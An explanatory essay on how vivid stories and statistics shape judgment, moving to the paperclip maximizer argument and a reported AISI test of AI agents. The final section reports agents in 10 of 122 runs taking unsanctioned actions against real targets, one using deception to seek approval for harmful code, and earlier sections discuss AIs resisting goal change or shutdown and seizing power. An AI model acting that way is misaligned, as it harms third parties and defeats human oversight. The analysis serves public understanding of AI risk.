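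One possible reason is that people form an opinion of the mother while they read, and later remember the opinion without needing to recall the toothbrush. The effect on judgment would then come from how convincing or likable the details seemed at the time. But a recall test is also a rough measure of what came to mind when someone made a judgment. Suppose the true correlation between what came to mind and the judgment is 0.3, and recall scores correlate 0.6 with what came to mind. The expected correlation between recall scores and judgments is then only 0.18, and a study of 80 people would have about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result therefore counts against Nisbett and Ross's explanation but doesn't refute it.

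### The story-statistic gap

Another way to test the role of memory is to ask people for the same judgment twice, with no new information in between. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) did this in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* with online participants and three imaginary products. For each product, participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. They knew that any number of positive reviews was equally likely, so their estimate should have started at 50%.

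Each person then received a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third. A typical statistic was that four of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. Each story gave the rating from one randomly selected review and described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences. In one, a man called Justin waited a long time at a restaurant, got stale fish from a rude waiter and vowed never to return.

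People gave their estimates immediately and again a day later. They knew from the start that they would need the information again, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $30. The final sample was 985 people. These are the average results for statistics and for stories whose details matched the rating:

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from 50%, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
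| Shift from 50%, a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the shift lost | 73% | 32% |
| People who recalled the type of information and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

Any difference in how convincing or informative people found the stories and statistics should already show up in their immediate estimates, so the change over the next day is mostly due to memory. The recall figures support this. If everyone who remembered the information kept their original estimate and everyone else went back to 50%, the average shift a day later would be 27% of 20.6 points for statistics, or about 5.5, and 61% of 18.3 points for stories, or about 11.2. The actual shifts were 5.6 and 12.3. Graeber and colleagues also found practically no gap among people who recalled the information correctly.

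When asked to write down anything they could remember about each product, 7% of people gave the correct statistics, while 45% mentioned descriptive details from the story. Only about 1.5% mentioned the estimate they had given the day before, so most people seem to have worked out a new estimate from whatever came to mind.

A statistic about 13 reviews and a story about one had similar immediate effects, and both deserved about the same shift. If every share of positive reviews is equally likely at first, and the product has a great many reviews, the chance that another one is positive is the number of positive reviews seen plus one, divided by the total seen plus two. After four positive reviews out of 13, the chance is 5/15, or 33%. After a single negative review, it is 1/3, also 33%. The larger sample makes people's estimate more stable, since one more negative review should lower it only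 to 31% in the first case but to 25% in the second.

Across all the products, the statistics justified an average shift of 22.0 points. The ratings in the stories justified 18.7, not counting anything people could learn from the descriptions. People's immediate estimates were therefore about right. A day later, they gave the statistics about a quarter of the weight they deserved and the stories about two thirds, so the stories did not have excess influence in this experiment.

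Forgetting can still let one case outweigh many when people have heard both about the same product. Suppose 100 people learn that ten of 13 reviews of a restaurant were positive, and then read Justin's story. Their estimate should be 69%. If their chances of remembering each piece of information the next day are the same as in the experiment, and the two are independent, the group would look like this:

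| What they remember | People | Correct estimate from what they remember |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 69% |
| Only the statistic | 11 | 73% |
| Only Justin's story | 45 | 33% |
| Neither | 28 | 50% |

The average estimate would be 48%, slightly unfavorable to a restaurant that most reviewers liked, even though nobody in the group has misjudged the evidence they remember or thinks one review is better evidence than 13. Graeber and colleagues didn't test this situation, because their participants never got a story and a statistic about the same product. Thinking about the restaurant might remind people of both the story and the statistic.

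### Similarity and interference

Graeber and colleagues explain the gap with a theory in which a question acts as a cue. The more a memory resembles the cue, the more likely people are to retrieve it, but other memories that resemble the cue can come to mind instead. Stale fish and a rude waiter fit a restaurant but not a bicycle, while "four of 13" could fit either.

A simple version of the theory makes the chance of retrieving a memory equal to its similarity to the cue, divided by the total similarity of all the memories competing for retrieval. Say Justin's story has a similarity of 10 to a question about the restaurant, a statistic about the restaurant has a similarity of 4, and whatever people remember about each other product has a similarity of 1. The chances of retrieval then depend on how many products people have to keep apart:

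| Products | Story | Statistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Three | 83% | 67% | 17 points |
| Six | 67% | 44% | 22 points |

In further experiments, the story-statistic gap did grow as the number of products rose from one to three and then six. The theory also predicts that stories about similar things should interfere with each other. If the other two products were also restaurants with stories about bad meals, each with a similarity of 5, the chance of retrieving Justin's story would fall from 83% to 50%. Graeber and colleagues found that the influence of stories faded faster when the stories resembled each other. So someone who has heard one story about a Volvo breaking down may remember it better than someone who has heard 20 and can't tell them apart, although the second person may well remember that Volvos break down.

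Before publication, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) had weak or mixed evidence that people recall a story better when its content is more similar to the question. The published version reports this effect and treats such similarity as the main cause of the gap.

Similarity may also explain some errors that psychologists have attributed to representativeness. *Memory and Representativeness* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people judge a hypothesis more probable when information about a case easily brings examples of that hypothesis to mind. If so, predicting by resemblance is closely connected to relying on what comes to mind, and the students who predicted that a pleasant young man would help a seizure victim may have done both.

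In the experiment that bears most directly on vividness, researchers gave everyone a statistic and asked some people to imagine a typical review to go with it. Imagining the review did not change their immediate estimates, but the statistic had more influence a day later and they recalled it better. The imagined review contained no new evidence, so the comparison came close to holding content constant. Unlike Shedler and Manis's analysis, the experiment also shows that when researchers changed what people remembered, their later judgments changed too. As in the mock trial, the effect on judgment appeared only after a delay.

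Participants recalled stories better than statistics even when the stories had no emotional detail. Of those who read stories with neutral details, 49% recalled the information correctly, compared with 61% for the emotionally consistent stories and 27% for statistics. About two thirds of the recall gap between stories and statistics therefore remained without the emotional content. Neutral stories still had concrete details, which may be enough to make a story easy to tell apart from other memories.

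### Stories that people know are irrelevant

Forgetting can't explain an effect that appears while people still have the facts in front of them. To test whether stories have too much influence even then, researchers need a case where the correct amount of influence is beyond dispute. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) told people that the information had nothing to do with the question, so the correct amount was zero.

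Their 1,500 participants estimated what share of analysts had rated each of four imaginary companies positively. As in the experiment with reviews, every share was equally likely at first. For each company, participants saw one analyst's rating, such as "A randomly drawn analyst thinks the company is good". For two of the companies, the analyst also explained the rating in a paragraph of praise or criticism. Participants knew there was a 50% chance that the analyst was talking about a different company. After giving a first estimate, they learned whether this was true and gave a second.

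Once participants learned that the analyst had been talking about another company, they should have gone back to exactly 50%. Their average estimate was still off in the direction of the rating, by 1.3 points after a rating alone and 4.2 points after a rating with a story. The story added about 2.9 points, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 4.0. Relative to the variation in individual answers, that difference is a d of about 0.17.

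Musolff and colleagues call the statement without a story a "statistic", but it is a single analyst's opinion. Their experiment therefore compares an opinion alone with the same opinion plus an explanation, when neither is relevant, rather than comparing one case with many.

Four further experiments dealt with the possibility that people had missed or forgotten the correction:

| Change to the experiment | Rating alone | Rating with story |
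|---|---|---|
| Correction on the same screen as the question | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| People had to confirm that they had read the correction | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| No first estimate before the correction | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| People knew the information was irrelevant before seeing it | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The last version is especially informative because people never had a reason to use the story, so they could not have formed a belief on good grounds and then failed to undo it.

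A relevant rating would justify a shift of about 17 points, from 50% to 67%. The average shift of 4.2 points could mean that everyone moved about four points, or that a quarter of people treated the irrelevant rating as relevant and the rest ignored it. People can confirm that they have read a correction and still not act on it.

Musolff and colleagues asked 2,000 people in two of the experiments whether they had used the irrelevant story. Among those who said they had not, the story moved estimates by an average of 1.0 points, compared with about 3.7 for everyone. The 1.0 is statistically significant, but the difference from a rating alone (0.9 points) is not. Most of the effect came from people who said they had used the story. They may have known it was affecting them but been unable to correct for it, as Musolff and colleagues suggest, or they may have thought it was reasonable to use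 it. The evidence for an influence that people don't notice is fairly weak.

### Praise, blame and vividness

Musolff and colleagues attribute their results to mental simulation. In their theory, a glowing description of a company brings other successful companies to mind, which raises people's idea of what is normal. When people learn that the description is irrelevant, they can discard the rating, but they can't restore their earlier idea of what is normal.

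An experiment with 1,000 people supports part of this explanation, because people pictured and felt more after a story. On a seven-point scale, they rated their mental image of the company 3.7 for vividness after an irrelevant story and 3.0 after an irrelevant rating. They also described the company aloud, and software estimated their emotion from their tone of voice. The difference in estimated emotion between people who had heard praise and those who had heard criticism was about twice as large with stories as with ratings alone. But the experiment did not vary the vividness of the images while keeping the story the same, so the images could be a side effect of whatever changed people's estimates.

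The theory predicts that a neutral story will have less influence, because it doesn't bring to mind mainly good or mainly bad companies. In another experiment, the analyst still rated the company positively or negatively but then described it without praise or blame. One description said the company was in the software industry, had offices in several places and charged its clients on a recurring basis. Estimates were 1.7 points from 50% with the neutral stories, compared with 0.8 points with ratings alone.

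The 0.9-point difference is not significant, and Musolff and colleagues conclude that removing the evaluation eliminates the effect. But the plausible range, −0.7 to 2.4 points, includes the 2.4 points that the original stories added when people read them as text, so the neutral stories could have had just as much influence. Comparing the two experiments gives a difference of 1.5 points, with a plausible range of about −0.5 to 3.6. The results favor the theory, but they don't establish that neutral stories have less influence than evaluative ones.

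It is also doubtful that this has much to do with vividness. The positive story praised the "exceptional caliber" of a company's leaders and their focus on long-term value. That is rather pallid by Nisbett and Ross's definition, because it describes no particular event and is hard to picture. The neutral description of a software company is at least as concrete. The original stories did contain a strong opinion and several reasons for it.

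The comparison between text and video is closer to a test of vividness, because the video had an animated analyst read out the same words. Stories added 3.5 points on video and 2.4 in text, but the 1.1-point difference could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore show that irrelevant praise and criticism influence judgment somewhat more than they should, but not whether making them more vivid increases that influence.

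People were also slightly more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story (an average of 41.6 on a scale from 0 to 100) than after an irrelevant rating (37.6). In both conditions, people whose estimates were further from the correct answer tended to be more confident, and this tendency was stronger with stories (a correlation of 0.36, against 0.20 with ratings). Musolff and colleagues see this as a sign that stories make people most confident when they are most wrong. However, the correct answer was always 50%, which is also what someone says when they know nothing about a company. Many people who answered 50% may have reported low confidence for that reason, even though their answer was correct.

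Ecker and colleagues (2020) found that corrections in narrative form were no more effective than plain ones, whether people were tested soon after the correction or later. This is evidence against the idea that, if stories work through mental images, the best way to correct a story might be with another story, an approach Musolff and colleagues recommend trying.

### Clues that favor neither suspect

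Irrelevant details can also distort judgment without pushing people toward a conclusion. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked 128 people to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. In each of ten rounds, participants received a clue and then gave the probability that each suspect was guilty. They earned more for more accurate answers.

The researchers told all participants how the clues were generated. Each round's clue had a 45% chance of naming the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of naming the innocent one, and a 25% chance of naming neither. A clue that names a suspect has a likelihood ratio of 45/30, or 1.5, in favor of that suspect's guilt. A clue that names neither is equally likely whichever suspect is guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's judgment. The story's introduction gave an example of such a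 clue, in which an artist had drawn both suspects from eyewitness descriptions but the portraits looked very much alike.

A second group (112 people) had the same story, but in the rounds with no useful clue they got a message that there was no new information. A third group (139 people) had the same problem without a story. They had to work out which of two urns someone was drawing balls from. White balls, which were equally common in both urns, replaced the irrelevant clues.

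People given irrelevant clues often went back to exactly 50%, even when the earlier evidence strongly favored one suspect. Suppose three clues have pointed to the blacksmith and none to the baker. Each clue multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the odds are about 3.4 to 1 and the probability that the blacksmith did it is 77%. Someone then sees an irrelevant clue and changes their answer to 50%. If the next clue points to the blacksmith, their answer should be 84%, but if they start again from 50%, it will only reach 60%. In the experiment, people's answers after the next useful clue were, on average, close to what they would have been if they had started again from 50%.

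| | Irrelevant clues in a story | White balls from an urn | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change after an uninformative round | 14.2 points | 10.3 points | 5.1 points |
| People whose answers best fitted a rule of going back to 50% | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

The story itself can't be the whole explanation, because people who had the same story with "no information" messages rarely went back to 50%. It is less clear how much putting the irrelevant details in a story added. The share of people who fitted the pattern was about 15 percentage points higher with the story than with the urns (plausible range 4 to 26). But when Albertazzi and colleagues compared how often people went back to 50% after the same amount of evidence, the story and the urns did not differ significantly.

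It is also unclear why people did this. Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that an extra clue might make people unsure how to interpret the earlier ones, or that 50% might feel like the safe answer when they are unsure. Some people may instead have misunderstood the question and judged only the latest clue rather than all the clues together. They would say 60% after a clue naming the blacksmith and 50% after an irrelevant clue. Their answers would look much like those of someone who had thrown out the earlier evidence, and none of the four rules the researchers fitted to the answers describes this misunderstanding.

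People who read Kahneman and Tversky's uninformative sketch of Dick similarly answered about 50% and ignored proportions they otherwise used correctly. Nisbett later contributed to research on the "dilution effect", in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of useful evidence. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that this effect has not always appeared when people judge evidence one piece at a time. In a 2004 experiment by LaBella and Koehler, people who judged evidence this way largely ignored the neutral evidence.

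People who keep going back to 50% can take longer to reach a decision. In a simulation based on the experiment, simulated people who waited until they were 95% sure of one suspect needed a median of 74 clues when a quarter of the clues were irrelevant details, compared with 42 when "no information" messages replaced those details. The simulation assumes that people would go back to 50% as often over dozens of rounds as they did over ten.

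### How both results can be right

Irrelevant stories pushed people toward a conclusion in one experiment and away from any conclusion in the other, but these results need not conflict, because the irrelevant material was different. Musolff and colleagues used praise and criticism, which favor a particular answer even when they are about the wrong company. The clues about the thefts named neither suspect, so they gave people no reason to favor either one. The neutral company descriptions are more like those clues, and they had no clear effect on people's estimates.

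The starting points also differed. In the experiment with companies, people began at 50%, and 50% was still the right answer after the correction. Someone who responded to irrelevant information by going back to 50% would have appeared rational. In the theft investigation, useful clues had usually moved people away from 50% first, so going back was a visible mistake. Neutral details might therefore have the same effect in both experiments, even though only the theft investigation could detect it.

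An experiment could separate the two effects by first giving people good evidence that a company has a 77% chance of a positive rating. They would then read either a glowing, damning or neutral report that they knew was about another company, or a message that there was no news. If irrelevant stories only shift estimates in the direction of the story, the average estimate should rise above 77% after the glowing report, fall after the damning one and not change after the neutral one. If irrelevant details only make people discard earlier evidence, all three reports should bring the average closer to 50%. If both happen, the damning report should cause the largest error, and the glowing one might seem to have no effect because the two errors cancel out.

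### Small stakes and real decisions

The payments in these experiments gave people little reason to correct small errors. In the experiment with companies, an error of 4.2 points reduced the chance of a $30 bonus by less than 0.2 percentage points. Only one participant in ten could win the bonus, and only one of each person's eight estimates counted, so the error cost an average of about 0.07 cents. People might try harder to ignore an irrelevant story when choosing where to invest their savings, especially since most of the effect came from people who knew they had used the story.

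Higher stakes wouldn't necessarily help people who have forgotten a statistic, unless they expected to need it and wrote it down. Graeber and colleagues excluded participants who admitted writing it down. Outside an experiment, a careful buyer can take notes or look up the survey again before choosing a car, which should mostly eliminate the story-statistic gap.

Other features of the experiments could make their effects smaller than those in ordinary life. The products and companies were imaginary, the stories were short, and people had to remember only a few of them for a day. Someone who reads the news for a year sees thousands of figures that could interfere with each other, and stories far more moving than a sushi restaurant review. But people also hear important statistics repeatedly, and they may have firm opinions that one story won't change. The experiments can't show which of these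 differences matters most.

In a column reposted by the Japanese research institute RIETI, Graeber and colleagues advise communicators to present statistics shortly before people have to act and to rely on stories if there will be a delay. This makes sense for individuals who decide from memory, but jurors can remind each other of the evidence, even after a trial lasting weeks. If each of 12 jurors independently had the same 27% chance of recalling a statistic as people in the experiment, the chance that at least one could bring it up would be about 98%.

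## What the paperclip maximizer is evidence for

In the experiments with reviews, companies and thefts, researchers could calculate how much each piece of information should change people's judgments, because they had decided how to generate it. A thought experiment describes events that nobody has observed, so it is harder to say how much it should change anyone's mind. The best-known one about artificial intelligence is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that uses up everything, including people, to make paperclips. This scenario is only partly vivid by Nisbett and Ross's definition. A planet covered in paperclip factories is easy to picture, but the events are remote, and a reader's emotional response depends on whether they think about the paperclips or the people.

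### Two readings of the story

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the paperclip maximizer twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first uses the example to show that such an AI need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later uses it to show what could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing an AI's goals. The AI would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

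Neither passage explains where the goal comes from. The programmers might have asked for paperclips and got far too many, or they might have asked for something else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the first version, in which an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of maximizing paperclip production. Many retellings do the same. For example, in *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun presents the story as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI.

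The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that this misses the point. *Squiggle Maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, credits him with first mentioning the idea, on a mailing list for futurists. According to the entry, he has since explained that in the story he intended, people gave the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. AI researchers call this an inner alignment failure, as opposed to an outer alignment failure, in which people give the AI the wrong goal in the first place.

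The two readings suggest different remedies. If the factory owner's instructions caused the disaster, better instructions, such as an order for 10,000 paperclips and a limit on steel purchases, might have prevented it. If the AI never acquired the goal its developers intended, even perfect instructions would not have helped.

The vivid part of the story may have encouraged the misreading. Paperclips bring to mind factories, and with them managers who give orders. In Smith and Shaffer's terms, the image is then on topic but incongruent with the intended message. According to the LessWrong entry, paperclips were chosen to be bland, with less emotional load than curing cancer or winning wars. The forum's preferred term is now "squiggle maximizer", after tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. That name fits the intended message better but is harder to picture. Bostrom's factory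 could have produced the same misreading without the image, so the history of the example doesn't show that vividness caused it.

### The argument behind the story

On either reading, the story illustrates an argument with four premises:

1. A highly capable AI could have almost any goal.
2. Most goals would give it a reason to gain resources and to prevent people from stopping it.
3. Its developers fail to give it the goal they intend.
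4. It gains decisive power.
5. So it uses up what people need to live, and nobody can stop it.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The natural objection is that anything clever enough to take over the world would realize that paperclips are pointless. According to LessWrong, making nothing but paperclips would be stupid for a human, who would sacrifice love, life and variety, but an AI that doesn't value those things sacrifices nothing by its own standards. It also has no reason to adopt a better goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

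By the same reasoning, Bostrom points out, a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would have a reason to stay friendly, just as a true friend wouldn't take a pill that made him want to hurt you. He limits the argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and may have no top goal, and an AI that resembled humans in this respect might change its goals too.

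Bostrom calls the second premise the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to acquire metal and energy and to keep itself running, because making paperclips requires all three. The same reasoning applies to other goals. An AI that wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn all available matter into computers, and one that wanted to maximize smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The reasoning also applies to an AI with more than one goal, such as making both paperclips and staples.

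But "most goals" is a claim about how common something is, and people chose these examples because they illustrate the danger. All of them involve either maximizing something or solving a problem that may need enormous resources. An AI that wanted to make a hundred paperclips and then stop would seem harmless.

Bostrom's 2014 book argues that even an AI with a limited goal might never stop using resources. Suppose its only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still never be completely certain that it counted correctly. If another recount would raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, the recount is worth doing, however much energy it takes, because nothing else matters to the AI. This is a good argument, but an AI that put even a small value on saving energy would stop counting at some point. The argument is therefore quite convincing for an AI that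 cares about one thing without limit, and less convincing for goals in general.

The last two premises are predictions. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would probably be very powerful because it could plan better than people and invent new technologies. He also thinks that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, which would leave little time to react. LessWrong describes a slower route, in which society has already automated so much that an AI of modest general ability could take over the rest with some narrow trick. These are arguments for the fourth premise, but the story isn't evidence for it, because the story assumes that the AI can do what it likes.

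### How far the story should move a reader

Suppose a woman who has never heard of paperclip maximizers gives the four premises credences (degrees of belief) of 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplied together, they give a 1.3% chance of this kind of disaster. She then reads the story, looks hard for a contradiction in the idea of a brilliant AI with a pointless goal, and finds none. She raises her credence in the first premise to 0.9, and the total rises to 1.9%. If she says 10% instead, she has gone much too far. The last column shows what she would have to believe to justify that figure:

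| | Before the story | Justified by the story | One way to justify 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable AI could have almost any goal | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Most goals give it a reason to seek resources and resist being stopped | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Developers fail to give it the intended goal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| It gains decisive power | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All four | 1.3% | 1.9% | 10.1% |

The story justified multiplying her odds by about 1.5, but she multiplied them by 8.7, so her new odds are almost six times as high as they should be. Even if the story made her certain of the first two premises, the total would rise only to 3%, because she still thinks developers will probably succeed and the AI would probably not gain decisive power.

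The increase from 0.6 to 0.9 is fairly generous. It requires a likelihood ratio of 6, which would be right if she overlooked a real contradiction one time in six and never imagined one that wasn't there. A reader who is less sure of her ability to spot contradictions should raise her probability less.

The story's likelihood ratio for the premise that developers fail is close to 1, because Bostrom could have written the same story in 2003 whether developers were going to fail 1% or 90% of the time. Similarly, a buyer would have heard about the breakdown at a party whatever the true breakdown rate.

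A reader can still learn something from the story about how developers might fail. If she had assumed that an AI would automatically understand and share its developers' intentions, the story might make her notice that she had no reason to assume this. It would then be reasonable to raise the third credence from 0.3 to 0.4, which would bring the total to 2.5%. As with the mechanic who finds the badly placed bracket, the explanation matters rather than the number of cases. But Bostrom made up the AI, so his explanation, unlike the mechanic's, doesn't come from inspecting a real machine.

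Multiplying credences like this can also make a risk look too small. Suppose the woman thinks that AI systems in general have a 2% chance of gaining decisive power, but that one with the wrong goal and a reason to seek resources has a 10% chance. If she uses the 2% by mistake, her total before reading the story will be 0.25%, a fifth of what it should be. The 1.3% and the 1.9% also leave out other kinds of AI disaster. People could use AI to build weapons, for example, even if every system had the goal its developers intended.

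### Why readers might give it too much weight

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reports that 89% of 88 students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

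Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That can't explain another experiment that Yudkowsky describes, in which 125 students chose one of three sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They would win $25 if their sequence came up. 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red, although another option was the same sequence without the first green. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it contains the shorter one and needs one more green, so at any point in the rolls it is only two thirds as likely.

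The fallacy also seems to affect forecasts. In the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations, and gave significantly higher estimates. Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy* that nobody in the first group could have taken the question to mean "suspension but no invasion", because they never saw the version that mentioned an invasion.

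However, comparing two groups doesn't show that any individual analyst was inconsistent. Analysts who read about Poland may have realized that a suspension was more likely than they had thought, and might have given an even higher probability for a suspension from any cause if asked. A better experiment would include a third group that first considered an invasion of Poland and then estimated the probability of a suspension from any cause. If that group's estimates were higher than those for the invasion and suspension together, the original difference might have come from analysts thinking of a cause they had overlooked.

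Hardly anyone thinks that an AI will literally make paperclips. If one in 10,000 of the AIs in the woman's 1.9% wanted paperclips, the story as told would have a probability of about one in 530,000. The greater danger is probably that the steps follow each other so naturally that a reader stops asking how likely each one is. People tend to overestimate how likely a whole series of events is. Seven independent events that each have a 90% chance will all happen only 48% of the time.

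In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky imagines a futurist whose forecast involves China, and asks how the futurist knows it will be China, since each detail needs its own support. Vivid details can also lead people to prepare for the wrong thing. Yudkowsky suggests people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a Chinese nanotechnology attack than for a defense against nanotechnology attacks by anyone, although the defense would be more useful.

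Detailed reassurances have the same weakness. If humanity's safety depends on five safeguards all holding, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of safety is about 59%. A vivid account of how the safeguards work may make that chance seem much higher.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), published a year before his paperclip example, suggests another reason for suspicion. Films and novels may shape people's sense of which futures are realistic. If so, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, an error Bostrom calls "good-story bias". Many films show heroes fighting off robots, but few show everyone suddenly dying without warning, because that would be dull to watch.

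Correcting for good-story bias can raise a person's estimate of the total risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 6% chance of a war against robots and a 1% chance of sudden extinction. After allowing for the influence of films, they might revise these to 2% and 7%, which raises the total from 7% to 9%. Bostrom thought the correction might increase the overall probability of such disasters. It is also unclear whether the correction should make the paperclip maximizer seem more or less likely, because it is memorable but has no heroes, no villain and not much of a plot.

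In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky says that more than half the time he introduces advanced AI, the first thing people mention is something like the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. A screenwriter can make robots rebel whether or not real ones ever would, so a film in which they do is not evidence that they will. The paperclip story is also fiction, so people can legitimately use it to explain an argument, but not as a precedent. One way to tell which use someone is making of it is to leave out the story and see whether they still have a reason for each premise.

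### Why readers might give it too little weight

The example could also make people take the argument less seriously than it deserves. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, a reposted magazine article, calls the scenario "apparently silly", but then treats the point as serious. Someone who dismisses the scenario as silly may lower her estimate from 1.3% to 0.1%. Her odds would then be almost 13 times too low, a bigger error than that of the woman who raised her estimate to 10%. The silliness of paperclips is no evidence that developers will succeed. People chose paperclips for the example because no one was likely to build such an AI.

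An absurd example also gives critics details to attack. Arun disputes the assumption that a world devoted to paperclips would be a dystopia, and suspects it would be surprisingly rich. Others might point out that the factory's owner would run out of customers, or that no company would let a machine buy unlimited steel. These objections are reasonable for a factory, but they don't affect the argument unless they also apply to an AI that proves theorems or maximizes smiles. Kisielius and Sternthal's theory predicts that the story would make people less favorable to the argument if it mainly brought jokes and objections to mind.

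Availability could make AI seem either more or less dangerous. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) suggest that people who have just seen a film about killer robots may find AI more dangerous, and that people who repeatedly hear companies call their products safe may find it less so. They also suggest, following Yudkowsky, that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody can remember such an event. Yudkowsky compares this to people living on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst that could happen. The claims about AI are hypotheses rather than measurements, so they don't establish which influence is stronger.

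### What a concrete case can add

The philosopher John Norton holds that every thought experiment is an argument and justifies its conclusion exactly as well as that argument would without the story. Many philosophers disagree. If Norton is right, a reader who already understands the four premises should not change her mind when she hears about the paperclip maximizer.

Gendler (2007), in *Philosophical thought experiments, intuitions, and cognitive equilibrium*, tries to explain why imagining a particular case can affect people differently from an abstract description with the same content. She suggests that a suitably concrete case activates ways of representing the world that were inactive before, and so produces responses that may conflict with those to the abstract version. This would be a vividness effect, because the two versions have the same content, but it need not be an error.

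For example, a man may agree that intelligence and goals are independent, and then assume that a very intelligent AI would know better than to harm anyone. When he imagines an AI working out how to get more steel, with no interest in whether paperclips are worthwhile, he notices that he never really accepted the abstract claim. The story gives him no new evidence about AI, but it makes his beliefs more consistent. Norton could accept this, because the man was already justified in believing the conclusion and had failed to draw it.

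Gendler's account explains why the two responses differ, but not which is right. A story about a brilliant and patient robot nurse is as concrete as one about paperclips, and it might leave the same man feeling that intelligence and kindness naturally go together. He should therefore consider several cases with different goals and temperaments. If he accepts the first premise when he thinks about paperclips and rejects it when he thinks about the nurse, he is responding to the characters rather than the argument. Several cases would also have helped readers see that the original story wasn't about factories.

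### Ten runs out of 122

Records of what AI systems have done can help test the premises that an invented story can't support. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released one such record, *Incident Report*, in August 2026. It describes a test in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps on their own) had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs (8%), an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used deception to seek approval for it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

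News coverage focused on that case. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* has "a heap of deception" in its headline and describes the worst case before it gives the number of runs. The article also reports the test conditions, but a reader who remembers only the deception won't know how often it happened.

The worst case is also a poor guide to frequency because it depends on how many runs there were. If one run in 100 produced something this serious, there would be a 71% chance of at least one such case in 122 runs, but only a 10% chance in ten runs. A larger test will tend to have a more serious worst case even if the agents are no more dangerous.

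One case can still refute a general claim. AISI says it had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed such an instruction. The worst case alone shows that these models sometimes need one.

The 8% has problems of its own, because it combines seven models that behaved very differently:

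| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The headline figure would have been 21% if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and about 1% if it had left that model out. If the runs are treated as independent, the plausible range is about 4% to 14% for the combined rate and about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind, and most of the 19 recorded actions came from one sustained effort.

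The test conditions limit what anyone can conclude from either the worst case or the 8%. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination that the public can't buy. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable to the agent within the intended limits. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than a simulation, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. But agents sometimes went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistaken instructions aren't the whole explanation.

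Experts disagree about how much the incident shows. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She sees it as another case of a system finding a shortcut to the goal people gave it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, finds it significant that agents from several developers have chosen unauthorized routes even though developers have enormous financial incentives to prevent this.

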